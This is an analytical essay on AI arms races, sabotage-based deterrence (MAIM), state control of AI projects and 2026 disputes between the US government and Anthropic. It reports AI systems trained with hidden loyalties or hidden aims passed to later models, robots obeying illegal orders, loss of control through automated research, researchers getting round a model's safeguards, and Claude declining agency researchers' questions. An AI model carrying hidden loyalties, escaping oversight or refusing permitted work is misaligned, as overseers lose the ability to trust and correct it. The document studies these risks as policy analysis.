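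AI may be closer to the unstable case than battleships were. Taxpayers tire of paying for battleships, which earn nothing, but a data centre can sell its services, so the cost term could be weak for AI. If a small lead matters a great deal, fear will also be stronger. But nobody has measured these quantities for AI, and people don't have to behave as the equations predict. Richardson said the equations describe what people would do if they did not stop to think. A runaway build-up is also not the same as a war, and how often one leads to the other has to be estimated statistically.

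### The race to superintelligence

Racing to build AI differs somewhat from arming, because a project can hurry without buying weapons, but the difference matters less if the finished system could disarm other states. Katzke and Futerman accept, for the sake of argument, two assumptions made by people who want the United States to race. The first is that the first superintelligence will give its owner a decisive military advantage, and the second is that governments are rational, well informed and mainly concerned with survival. They argue that if both are true, racing is self-defeating.

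War is the most immediate danger. A rival that shares the assumptions will regard the leader's project as a threat to its existence, and it may decide that a limited attack is less risky than letting the project finish. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the leader to avoid this. Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence means, but then they are not racing and the leader has no need to hurry. The leader might hide its progress, but enormous data centres and power supplies are hard to hide. Or the rivals might think they could win, but then the race is too close to leave the leader any time for safety. Better security would not help, because a rival that cannot steal the work has more reason to bomb it.

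The argument against racing when rivals have not yet understood the technology's importance is too quick. A government might expect its rivals to understand within a few years and race to finish before then. That plan is coherent, but a very large and well-publicised national project would probably alert them.

Katzke and Futerman also think a decisive advantage makes loss of control more likely. To beat every other army and every other advanced AI system, an AI would probably have to improve very suddenly, which would leave engineers less time to learn how to control it. An AI able to defeat the world's armies would also be the most dangerous kind to lose control of. If the United States won the race and kept control of its AI, the few people in charge would have the same advantage over their own country as over its enemies, and American democracy might not survive.

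They conclude that racing is a *trust dilemma*, or Stag Hunt. In their illustrative payoffs, each side gets 10 if both refrain and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state should then refrain if it thinks the chance that its rival will refrain is greater than one in nine. But they also give an example in which a cautious state races. The United States thinks there is a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States does not. If it considers both outcomes equally disastrous, it builds. The example leaves out the risk of war. If building also brought a separate risk of ruinous war above about 11%, refraining would be the better choice, so the right choice can depend on a probability that no government knows.

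Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach a similar conclusion by adjusting a payoff table. They start with the payoffs they attribute to people who favour racing to *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as the best people at every kind of mental work. Racing alone is worth 4, mutual restraint 3, racing together 2 and restraint alone 0. They cut racing together to 1 because a race makes catastrophes more likely, and racing alone to 3 because a lead may not be decisive. They then raise mutual restraint to 5 because cooperation could make AI safer for everyone, which turns the game into a Stag Hunt.

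They warn readers not to put much weight on the exact numbers, but even their order depends on the last adjustment. Before it, racing alone and mutual restraint are both worth 3, while racing against a racer is still better than refraining. A state is therefore never worse off racing than refraining, whatever its rival does. The argument depends on cooperation having extra value, and a government that thinks cooperation impossible has no reason to raise the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5.

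Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give more substantial reasons for the two cuts. An AI system might dominate rivals whose systems were far behind but not those just one step behind, and rivals could stay close by stealing the leader's models. Racing also leaves less time for safety research. If it makes AI progress twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of systems. And a state that races makes its rivals more likely to race, partly by convincing them that restraint is hopeless. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not say what a state should do if its rival is certain to race regardless. They consider that case unrealistic, but it is the one that most worries advocates of racing.

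Rendall and colleagues divide the dangers of a race into three kinds: a rival may win, the race may cause a war, and everybody may lose control of the result. Most arms races carry only the first two. They add that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments could each believe they are the stronger and go to war expecting to win. One of them might not know that a cyberattack had already compromised it.

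Rendall and colleagues also criticise Aschenbrenner's plan to gain a long lead and spend part of it on safety. The plan works only if rivals let the leader get that far and the leader then wants to slow down. They complain that the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would do what its makers intended.

They think policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which makes a preventive war less likely for now. This weakens the case against arming, but the risk of war could rise quickly if a rival saw clear signs of an intelligence explosion.

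### If the rival wants conquest

The argument so far assumes that the rival arms out of fear. In a 1976 book, Jervis called this the *spiral model* and compared it with the *deterrence model*, in which the rival wants what others have and holds back only when it expects to fail. The models lead to opposite advice. Arming against a frightened rival makes it more dangerous, while reassurance calms it. A greedy rival is kept in check by others' weapons and learns from concessions that threats work.

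Jervis accepts that the spiral model can be wrong. He thinks British leaders in the 1930s were too alert to the security dilemma. Partly because of their views about how the First World War had begun, they assumed that Hitler had limited grievances which a fairer settlement could satisfy. Their policy would have suited a Germany that only wanted to be safe, but against Hitler it helped to bring disaster on Europe. Proponents of arming fear that the same could happen with AI if one side holds back and the other uses the time to finish a system that will let it dictate terms.

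The worked example shows how little suspicion this takes. Suppose a greedy B always arms and a peaceful B always refrains. A should refrain only if p is above 2/3, so it should arm if it sees more than one chance in three that B is greedy. But a peaceful B with the same doubts about A will arm too. Two peaceful states can therefore end up armed against each other even though each reasoned correctly from what it knew.

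Uncertainty about the value of a lead has a similar effect. The political scientists Acharya and Ramsay study states that have only imprecise information about how much they would gain by defecting alone, and so cannot be sure whether they are in a Prisoner's Dilemma or a Stag Hunt. Governments are in much the same position with AI. In the example, suppose A thinks arming alone has a 25% chance of being worth 5 and a 75% chance of being worth 3. The average is 3.5, and A now needs to be 80% sure of B's restraint before showing restraint itself. If the two values are equally likely, no amount of confidence in B is enough.

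A decisive advantage would also make misplaced trust harder to correct. Britain was able to rearm after it misjudged Hitler, though it suffered terrible losses. A state that let its rival finish a superintelligence first might not get a second chance. Jervis recommends inspections and splitting a large bargain into many small ones, so that neither side loses much if the other cheats. These measures help only while a single betrayal would be bearable. A rival that is sincerely peaceful today may also have different leaders by the time its system is ready.

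Critics of arming can partly answer this by pointing out that a rival's weapons are poor evidence of greed, because a frightened state buys weapons too. The people who describe the rival as greedy may also have something to gain. Rendall and colleagues report that much of the lobbying behind talk of a race with China comes from the technology industry, and they compare it with earlier cases in which interested groups exaggerated foreign threats. China may still be a threat, but the lobbying is a reason to want better evidence before deciding that its government would race regardless of what others did.

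Greed does not always make racing attractive either. A would-be conqueror loses everything if its AI escapes its control, just as a peaceful state does, so it must also be confident that it can keep control. But Turchin and Denkenberger expect the person who launches first to be both greedy and confident.

The deterrence model also supports arming less strongly than it first appears to. The condition for preventive attack does not depend on motives, so the danger from either a conqueror or a frightened state is a reason to build the ability to retaliate, not the ability to disarm others.

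Sometimes both models apply at once. The political scientist Charles Glaser, in *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997), treats the security dilemma as the rational basis of the spiral model. Elsewhere he points out that a state can be both greedy and insecure, so the threats that restrain its greed also make it more afraid. Jervis thinks a state is best placed when it would survive being cheated but would still lose heavily if cooperation broke down. It can then wait before reacting, and others have some influence over its behaviour. A state with missile submarines and no means of destroying its rival's submarines is in roughly that position. A company cannot reach it, because it cannot lawfully own a force that would deter a government. Its guards and locks would frighten few people, but anything much stronger would alarm a fearful state and still not stop a greedy one.

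## The case for leaving every project open to sabotage

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that the great powers keep their AI projects exposed enough for a rival to wreck, unlike a missile submarine, which deters an attack because it would survive one. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation. Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They named the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) after Mutual Assured Destruction (MAD), the Cold War situation in which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike.

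### How the threat would work

If one state is about to become the only one with superintelligence, its rivals have a reason to stop it, whether they expect it to use the system against them or to lose control of it. Promises will not reassure them, and Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, point out that Russia would take no comfort from an American promise to use superintelligence only peacefully.

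Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang agree with people who want the leader to arm that its rivals are likely to attack, but they conclude that a leader who expects sabotage may never try for dominance. In *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a short version of the argument published in TIME, they predict that this deterrence will become the norm as governments recognize it.

Hendrycks and Khoja most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely by themselves. They think this is the most likely way for a small lead to become an overwhelming one. They also think it is a likely way to lose control of the resulting AI, because people would supervise very little of the work, so even the leader's allies would have reason to worry.

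A rival would start by spying, then secretly interfere with the training of AI systems, then launch open cyberattacks, and only then strike data centres or their power supply. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds attacks on the supply of AI chips. Oscar Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* also includes killing leading researchers and, at the extreme, using nuclear weapons. Starting with the mildest measures gives the other side repeated chances to back down.

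Hendrycks and Khoja think such threats are believable because advanced AI is fragile. It depends on billions of dollars of hardware in buildings too large and hot to bury easily. In 2025 they described security at most AI companies as remarkably lax. They also thought a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

This situation could lead to panicky attacks, so the three proposers recommend steps to stabilise it. Governments would tell one another which kinds of project they would attack and in what order they would escalate. They would build data centres far from towns, so that a strike killed fewer people, and open them to inspection, so that nobody bombed a site that only ran consumer services. They would also limit how well they protected their projects.

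### Why protection becomes a danger

On this view, a project that makes itself invulnerable endangers everybody. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who discuss MAIM as an alternative to racing, explain that if a project could resist hackers and saboteurs, its rivals could threaten it only with missiles, and in a crisis they would have no option between a protest and an act of war. Hendrycks and Khoja go further, and would take a state's decision to harden its project and dismiss demands for openness as proof of hostile intentions.

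MAIM implies nearly the opposite of the advice to arm, since even guards and locks become suspect if they can keep out a foreign intelligence service. Delaney argues that people who prefer MAIM to an American race should leave cyber security below the highest standard, so that other states can see into American projects and hack them instead of bombing them. If they prefer the race instead, they should harden data centres, learn to spread training across many sites, and threaten severe retaliation for sabotage.

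In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney describe a similar alternative in which the United States would also hide how advanced its projects were. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed limits. A defender of MAIM replied in the comments that a threat of all-out retaliation amounts to "effective hardening", since a data centre is equally safe whether rivals are afraid to attack it or unable to. In Fearon's model, such a threat protects the leader by making the rival wait. Supporters of MAIM see this delay as a problem because the leader could use it to finish its superintelligence.

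But a project cannot easily choose who gets in. A flaw that lets in a foreign government's hackers may also let in criminals. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists, and a company that left its systems easy to steal for the sake of stability would make that harder.

### How it compares with nuclear deterrence

Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make nuclear deterrence work and find most of them missing or doubtful in MAIM. The most important features can be summarized as four conditions.

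| What deterrence needs | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals can see the forbidden act | Satellites and radar detect missile launches | Large data centres are visible, but the abilities of the systems inside are not |
| Everyone knows which act is forbidden | A nuclear attack | Perhaps fully automated AI research, which may arrive by small steps |
| The response will work in time | Surviving submarines can hit back at any point | Sabotage has to succeed before the project does, and may only delay it |
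| The response will not start something worse | Retaliation is already the worst outcome, so both sides avoid provoking it | The saboteur strikes first, and the victim may strike back |

Wildeford and Delaney also object that a victim might not know who had attacked it, and might not be able to hit back. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this is a misunderstanding of the proposal. Under MAIM a state disrupts a project that it regards as an imminent threat, rather than waiting to be attacked and then retaliating. The prospect of disruption can deter the project's owner whoever the saboteur turns out to be. They call this pre-emption, though by the usual definitions it is prevention, and compare it with American action against Iran's nuclear programme.

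Their reply deals with the point about attribution, but it makes the comparison with MAD less reassuring. Michael Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the American research institute RAND, says MAIM reverses the logic of MAD. MAD worked because neither side could gain by striking first, so a frightened government could safely wait for better information. Under MAIM, a government that waits may lose its last chance to act. Hendrycks and Khoja think such comparisons are unhelpful. They say MAIM needs to hold only for some years, until states can build a deterrence regime whose stability they can verify.

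### Seeing the project and recognising the forbidden act

The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold examines the problem of visibility in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025). A spy agency can count chips and data centres, but these are unreliable signs of progress. If China stockpiled chips for a national cloud computing service, American officials might mistake it for a bid for superintelligence. They could just as easily miss real progress. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model it had developed with considerably less money and much less infrastructure than leading American models needed, and senior American policymakers professed surprise. An agency that counted only hardware would have missed the improvements in method that made R1 possible.

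A worked example shows how often a reasonably good agency could be wrong. Suppose a rival runs a dangerous project in 5% of years. The agency raises the alarm in 90% of those years, and also, mistakenly, in 10% of the others. The chance that an alarm is correct is then

(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 0.045 / 0.14, or about 32%.

A government that attacked at every alarm would be wrong two times out of three.

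Better spying would reduce these errors, but Arnold notes that the access that lets a state watch a rival's project also lets it steal the work and speed up its own project. The rival also has a strong reason to spread false reports that its project is lagging.

Knowing which act is forbidden is harder still. David Abecassis, in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), doubts that a ban on fully automated research would draw a usable line. AI already speeds up AI research, and the speed-up grows smoothly, so a state could keep taking steps too small to justify an attack, a tactic known as salami slicing. Developers struggle to predict what their next system will be able to do, and they often find ways to make it more capable after training. A foreign government would know even less. A 2026 report from CNAS, an American think tank, likewise allows that the arrival of AGI may be neither a distinct nor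 an observable event.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a line need not be precise. American generals have said that they might respond to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has taken down the American power grid to test the threat. Delaney gives a similar example. Russia does not know exactly what one of its aircraft must do before a NATO country shoots it down, but the uncertainty still restrains it. These vague threats work, but both concern sudden acts that everybody would notice, whereas it might be impossible to tell in which month a company's research had become fully automatic.

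Abecassis also finds the plan circular, because states are supposed to gain inspections by threatening sabotage but need inspections to know when sabotage is justified. They could avoid this problem by threatening things unrelated to dangerous AI, but that would look like blackmail. Hendrycks and Khoja would start with ordinary spying and let inspections develop from it as each side came to prefer being able to see the other's projects. This is plausible if both sides fear a race more than they fear exposure, but it fails if either thinks it can win in secret.

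### Stopping it in time and without a war

Estimates of how much time a rival would have differ widely. Abecassis thinks automated research could produce a decisive lead within days or weeks, while Hendrycks and Khoja say the projected time is months to years in most cases. They add that if progress did prove too fast, states could use inspections to enforce an earlier limit.

Even with enough time, sabotage may not be very thorough. Engineers watch training runs closely, so they would probably notice if somebody corrupted one, and could go back to a saved copy. Abecassis notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of the machines it could have reached. He has also taken part in or observed exercises in which players act out a contest over superintelligence. The American and Chinese sides commonly sabotaged each other, but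 both kept going at a slower pace. He had not yet seen a game in which sabotage stopped AI development altogether, though he admits that the sample is small.

Delaney suggests the subtler method of planting hidden flaws in a rival's AI, or merely claiming to have done so. The rival might then not dare to use the system for anything military. That could take away much of the advantage without destroying any buildings.

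Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, are sceptical about overt attacks. Mazarr later summarised their view that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. If this is right, the threat of sabotage depends mostly on covert methods, which a determined owner can recover from.

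The victim might also retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a very damaging cyberattack. Hendrycks and Khoja cite the same kind of threat to show that vague red lines work. If it deters attacks on American power stations, it should also deter attacks on American AI projects, and MAIM would fail because the saboteur would back down instead of the developer. China could start with small, deniable acts to avoid retaliation, but those are also the least likely to stop the project.

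Rehman and colleagues feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side would watch the other with near-paranoid intensity. They also described threats of sabotage as unilateral and coercive. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the bid for dominance is the coercive act and that sabotage is self-defence against it. They say the paranoia would exist in any race to superintelligence, even if nobody had heard of MAIM.

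They are partly right, because a government afraid of losing everything would consider sabotage anyway. But the advice to leave projects exposed comes only from MAIM, and it affects what happens after a false alarm. A mistaken attack is more likely if projects are easy to hack, but it would probably be less deadly, whereas a government facing well-protected projects would hesitate longer and might then use missiles. The proposal assumes that frequent small mistakes are better than rare large ones, provided that the small ones do not escalate.

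### Whether the threat would change the leader's mind

A threat can be carried out successfully and still fail to deter. In the first version of the arming game, mutual restraint was worth 4 to each side. Let V be what the leader gains if it races alone and succeeds, s the chance that sabotage prevents this, and f the value to the leader of a project that its rival has sabotaged. Racing is then worth

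(1 − s)V + sf.

If V is 5 and f is 1, because the state has wasted its money, racing is worth 5 − 4s. That is less than 4 whenever s is above 25%, so even clumsy sabotage would be enough to deter racing. But Hendrycks and Khoja believe the prize is enormous. If V is 20, racing is worth 20 − 19s, and sabotage has to work more than 84% of the time to deter it. The reasons they give for expecting sabotage are therefore also reasons for the leader to risk racing.

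Rehman and colleagues object that a state loses about as much by giving up its project as by having a rival destroy it. If so, f is close to 4, and with V at 20 the leader does better to race unless sabotage is certain to succeed. Abecassis objects that sabotage only delays the project. The leader would then still get the prize later, so f might be 15, and no amount of sabotage would make restraint more attractive.

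The saboteur could lower f a lot by attacking things other than AI. Theorists call this deterrence by punishment, as opposed to deterrence by denial, which only makes the forbidden act likely to fail. If punishment lowered f to −20, sabotage would need to work only 40% of the time. Abecassis thinks MAIM would probably have to rely on punishment, which is much more likely to lead to war.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM could still be useful if a state raced regardless. The state would have to spend heavily on protecting itself, which would slow its research. It might choose safer methods if rivals reserved their worst threats for automated research. Its refusal to stop would also reveal its intentions to everyone. These would be real gains, but they come from obstructing the leader, and if obstruction doesn't deter, the two sides are already in a low-level conflict. RAND's *Equilibrium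 Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* reaches a similar result using a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma between the United States and China. Both economies would grow most if the two countries cooperated, but they end up sabotaging each other. Adding "wonder weapons" or the chance to strike first makes the outcome worse.

Delaney breaks the forecast into three parts. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If China does expect this, he thinks there is a 60% chance that it will carry out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months. If it carries out such attacks, he gives a 60% chance that the United States will back down. The chance of all three happening is therefore about 25%.

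The figures are one person's judgement, but they show where people disagree. Someone who thinks nuclear weapons would still protect China from a superintelligence would lower the 70%. China has also issued many "final warnings" that came to little, so Washington might think China was bluffing. On the other side, most Americans care little about dominating the world and would care a great deal about avoiding a nuclear war. Delaney's second step also counts only attacks that take place, so his calculation leaves out the case where the threat alone prevents the race, which would be a complete success for MAIM.

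He separates this forecast from whether MAIM is desirable. Someone who thinks engineers cannot make superintelligence safe without a long pause might accept some strikes on data centres to get one, but someone who thinks MAIM is likely to end in nuclear war should prefer almost anything else.

### Moving the line or dropping the threat

Abecassis would keep the threat of sabotage but draw the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering large numbers of them in one place. Factories and large data centres are far easier to watch than research, and a state would have more time to act. But everybody would have to give up or postpone some of the benefits of advanced AI. The proposal is also much closer to an enforced treaty than to MAIM, whose supporters hope that ordinary AI development can continue.

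Mazarr would drop the threat. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, sooner in some fields than in others, and he thinks discoveries will take years to turn into factories and weapons. No single moment would then give one state the chance to dominate the rest. He expects more scattered dangers, such as terrorists designing a pathogen, criminals attacking power and water supplies, or AI systems doing unintended harm. Bombing a rival's data centres would prevent few of these.

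He calls his alternative Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress and cooperate against threats that both fear, such as biological terrorism. The United States would gather as much intelligence as it could about AI abroad and keep investing to avoid falling far behind. Above all, it would make itself hard to hurt by dispersing, hiding and defending its AI infrastructure and preparing society to cope with disruption. It would also keep enough means of retaliation that any attacker would expect to be punished.

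Some of these measures conflict. Mazarr wants the United States to be open about its intentions and also to conceal parts of its AI industry. If China hid its own data centres in the same way, American intelligence would know less about them. Beijing could also see steady investment meant only to keep up as an attempt to win. Mazarr concedes that leaders might be tempted to attack if they came to believe in a sudden, decisive threshold. His plan therefore suits a gradual transition, while MAIM is a response to a sudden one.

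In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) seek a strategy that depends less on which forecast is right. They propose that the United States aim to avoid disaster whatever course the race to AGI takes, rather than try to win or slow it. The country would make its AI industry able to survive attack and would develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces. They draw on the changes that stabilized the nuclear rivalry during the Cold War.

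If a state could withstand a rival's success, it would have much less reason to attack beforehand. Fearon's remedy for preventive war was for the leader to share some of its strength, but a rival with good countermeasures could maintain its chances of winning on its own. The effect depends on the type of countermeasure. Defences against drones would reassure a nervous neighbour more than weapons that could destroy its command centres, even if an American planner listed both as ways to counter AI-enabled forces.

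Both RAND proposals are better suited to a contest between states than to an accident. Protected data centres and a promise not to attack them would make it safer for a government to leave its rival's project alone. But they would also protect a project whose owner was about to lose control of it. Hendrycks and Khoja think even the leader's allies would want somebody to be able to stop the project in that case.

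## The case that only states under law should hold the weapons

A government can stop a project on its own soil without bombing it. It can send inspectors, obtain a court order or cut off the electricity, and it can do so early, while a mistake would still do little harm. People who would leave weapons to states argue that the same government should also protect the project from everybody else, and that a company with that protection has no need for weapons and no right to them.

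The sociologist Max Weber gave the classic statement of the underlying idea in a 1919 lecture, defining the state as the community that successfully claims a monopoly of legitimate force within a territory. A company can hire armed guards, but only with the state's permission, and the guards answer to its courts. Only the state may retaliate against a foreign enemy or disarm one.

In return for leaving weapons to the state, a company gets more than police protection against arsonists. If it thinks somebody has stolen its designs, it can go to court instead of stealing them back. Air defence protects its data centre along with the neighbouring town. Intelligence agencies can warn it that foreign spies have got into its network, which a guard at the gate would never notice.

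The American government's protection of AI companies has gaps. Harris and Harris (2025) claim in *America's Superintelligence Project* that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI company. They interviewed more than 100 specialists, many of them anonymous, and the public cases they cite fall well short of proving a claim that broad. They argue more convincingly that Beijing could know more about a company's newest system than Washington does, because American agencies may not spy on American companies and Chinese agencies face no such limit. Washington would then struggle to guard the system or to tell when it had become dangerous.

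### A company that outgrows its government

All this assumes that the state is stronger than the company. Ajeya Cotra argued on Planned Obsolescence in 2026 that a fast take-off could change that. The leading American AI companies have been within a few months of one another for the last couple of years. That gap hardly matters at the present pace, but an intelligence explosion could make it enormous.

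Cotra describes two ways such a company could endanger the state. It might sell its AI to the government, which would come to depend on it because only AI may be fast enough to repair the software flaws and catch the frauds that other AI makes possible. If the company had trained its systems to obey its chief executive, the government would in effect be run by double agents. Or the company might keep its best AI to itself and use it to develop weapons that threatened the US military. She calls this plausible but gives no probability.

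A company's weapons would be a more dramatic danger to a government than dependence on the company, but probably a less likely one. The company would have to turn designs into working weapons, which takes factories, materials and tests that the government could notice. It could make the government dependent without building anything suspicious, and perhaps without breaking a law until it gave the order to use that dependence against the government.

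One remedy would be to keep several companies at the same level. Cotra doubts that anybody could arrange this precisely, and a closer race would leave each company less time to make its systems safe. She is more interested in two rules. The first would require companies to sell anyone the models they use internally, so that none could keep a powerful system to itself. The second would require them to train their models to obey the law instead of the company, with internal controls to stop an executive from secretly training a model to do something else.

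The first rule would spread dangerous abilities as well as useful ones. A company with a model too dangerous to sell would have to stop using it. That might be good, but the company could no longer use the model to find and fix weaknesses before criminals found them. The second rule leaves open who decides what the law means when a president and a court disagree. Cotra says a third party would have to check that companies complied with either rule. That inspector would need the state's backing before any company became strong enough to refuse inspection.

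### Bringing the project into the state

Other writers want the government to take a much larger part. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner argues that no start-up can be trusted with superintelligence and predicts that the US government will have some kind of project of its own by 2027 or 2028. He thinks the government could work with the companies roughly as the Pentagon works with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, without owning them. In 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project" for AGI.

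Harris and Harris tried to work out what such a project would involve. They left open whether the government should nationalise the companies or hire them, but they wanted a new data centre with security built in from the start. That would be hard to do quickly, because American data centres rely on key components from China, which could contain hidden means of spying or sabotage, and most advanced chips come from Taiwan. Moving production to the United States would take years.

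They also want the project to disrupt similar projects in rival countries. American law might restrain the people in charge from abusing Americans, but it would not reassure Beijing, because China would face an armed leader backed by the whole American state. Leaving weapons to states therefore settles who should hold them inside a country, but the security dilemma between countries remains. It may even get worse, because a national superintelligence project with a mission to sabotage its competitors looks much less ambiguous from abroad than a company's data centre.

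Harris and Harris also fear that such a project could undo American democracy. They think an official appointed for four years might gain more power than any leader in history. To control that official, they propose a system modeled on the nuclear chain of command, in which some decisions need approval from several people and officers on the spot can make certain narrowly defined decisions themselves.

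The comparison with nuclear weapons is imperfect, as its proponents acknowledge. Somebody who controls a nuclear weapon decides little more than where to aim it and whether to launch, but an AI system can be asked for almost anything. The project would therefore need a way to check the instructions given to the system as well as the people who give them. Its overseers should talk directly to the researchers, because some AI companies use their policy staff to filter what officials hear. The overseers should also be able to halt the work if they find a serious security breach or signs that nobody can control the system.

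All these checks take time, and each additional overseer could leak secrets. Harris and Harris want both accountability to elected representatives and a small group with access to the most sensitive information. They do not say how many people would have to approve a major decision or who would choose them, though the value of the checks depends largely on both.

### A government that turns on its citizens

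The main objection to a state-run project is that the state may use it against its own people. Today even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers to fight, carry out orders and run the economy, and any of them can refuse. Forethought argues that advanced AI could remove this protection by replacing these people with systems loyal to one person.

Replacing human commanders with copies of one AI system could make a coup much easier. Suppose a president needs five commanders to join, and each has a 20% chance of agreeing, whatever the others do. The chance that all five agree is 0.2⁵, or about one in 3,000. Five copies of an AI system would probably all give the same answer, so if the system were as likely to agree as each commander, the chance would rise to about 20%. Real commanders influence one another, so one in 3,000 is too low, but a group of people is still harder to win over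 than one AI system.

This can happen without anyone planning a coup. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a military crisis leads officials to buy robot soldiers in a hurry. The makers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, without specifying which comes first if the two conflict. Some of the robots then obey illegal orders.

A chief executive who had replaced most of the staff with obedient AI systems could also tell them to hide the same loyalty in the next generation of models. Each generation would pass it on to the next, and a military could eventually buy one of these models. Researchers have already built small experimental models with hidden aims that they act on only when they get a chance. Testing might not find a hidden loyalty, especially if the company's technology was far ahead of the inspectors'. The plotters would not have to control a whole army, since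 coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the forces stayed out.

The political scientist Daniel Deudney made a related argument about nuclear weapons in *Bounding Power* (2007). A leader may have only minutes to decide whether to launch them, so one person makes the decision, and those whose lives depend on it have no say. Deudney considers this a kind of despotism, even in a democracy. He draws on older republican thinkers, who feared an overly powerful ruler at home as much as war with neighbouring states. Their usual remedy was to divide control of arms, as the early United States did between the federal government and the state militias.

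Forethought's proposed safeguards apply the same principle to AI. Developers would write rules against helping with a coup into their models' instructions and their government contracts. Independent groups would search the models for hidden loyalties, and the developers' security would have to guard against even their own senior executives. Several independent bodies would have access to the most capable systems. The government would buy military AI from more than one supplier, and no single person could command enough of it to seize power.

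Forethought advises against a single national project unless it is necessary to reduce some other danger. This conflicts with Harris and Harris, who want a small, closed group so that secrets can be kept from China. If several independent bodies have access, spies have more people to recruit, but a would-be dictator also has more people to persuade. The choice depends on how likely one thinks theft is compared with abuse by one's own leaders. Forethought concedes that a determined president might abolish the safeguards on the way to taking power, but replies that nobody can remove all of them alone, and that some leaders would never attempt a coup unless they saw a clear opportunity.

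### The American government and Anthropic in 2026

Two disputes in 2026 involving Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave some evidence about who controls whom in the United States. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Department of Defense in July 2025. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the company wanted assurances that nobody would use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The department wanted to use it for every lawful purpose.

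When the talks failed, the government designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which bars a supplier's products from defence work. It relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court. In California, a federal judge found that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for criticising its views on the use of AI. But on 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law, as ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reported.

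The court ruled 2–1 that the Pentagon could label Anthropic a supply chain risk. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as having "no reason to doubt" the company's noble intentions. But the majority thought the Pentagon could still reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude to stop it from doing military work. The law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) mentions two incidents that supported this fear. When researchers at one agency put questions to Claude, it declined to answer them, and the company had objected that an operation under discussion would breach its terms of use. The dissenting judge thought the law applied only to suppliers with malicious intent.

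Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged it to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

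Each side feared a small version of a danger described above. The department worried, as Cotra does, about depending on an AI whose maker could change its behaviour. Anthropic worried about a government that could use AI to watch its own citizens. The ruling also makes one of Forethought's safeguards riskier for developers. A developer that writes limits into its government contracts and builds them into its models may lose the contracts, no matter how good its reasons are, unless the full court decides that the reasons matter.

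The other dispute began on 12 June, three days after Anthropic released two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), a government letter that day ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known American use of export controls against a particular leading AI model.

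The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get around Fable 5's safeguards and make it identify flaws in software. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that weaker models could find the same flaws, though this is the company's account of its own product. Anthropic built a new filter and promised the government earlier access to future models, along with staff and computing power for joint research. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

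A letter was enough to make one of the world's leading AI companies withdraw its best products within hours. The state didn't need force, and nobody at the company seems to have considered using it. This is good evidence that the American state could control its AI companies in 2026. It is weaker evidence that the state could control the company Cotra has in mind, which would be far ahead of everyone and might no longer need customers or most of its staff.

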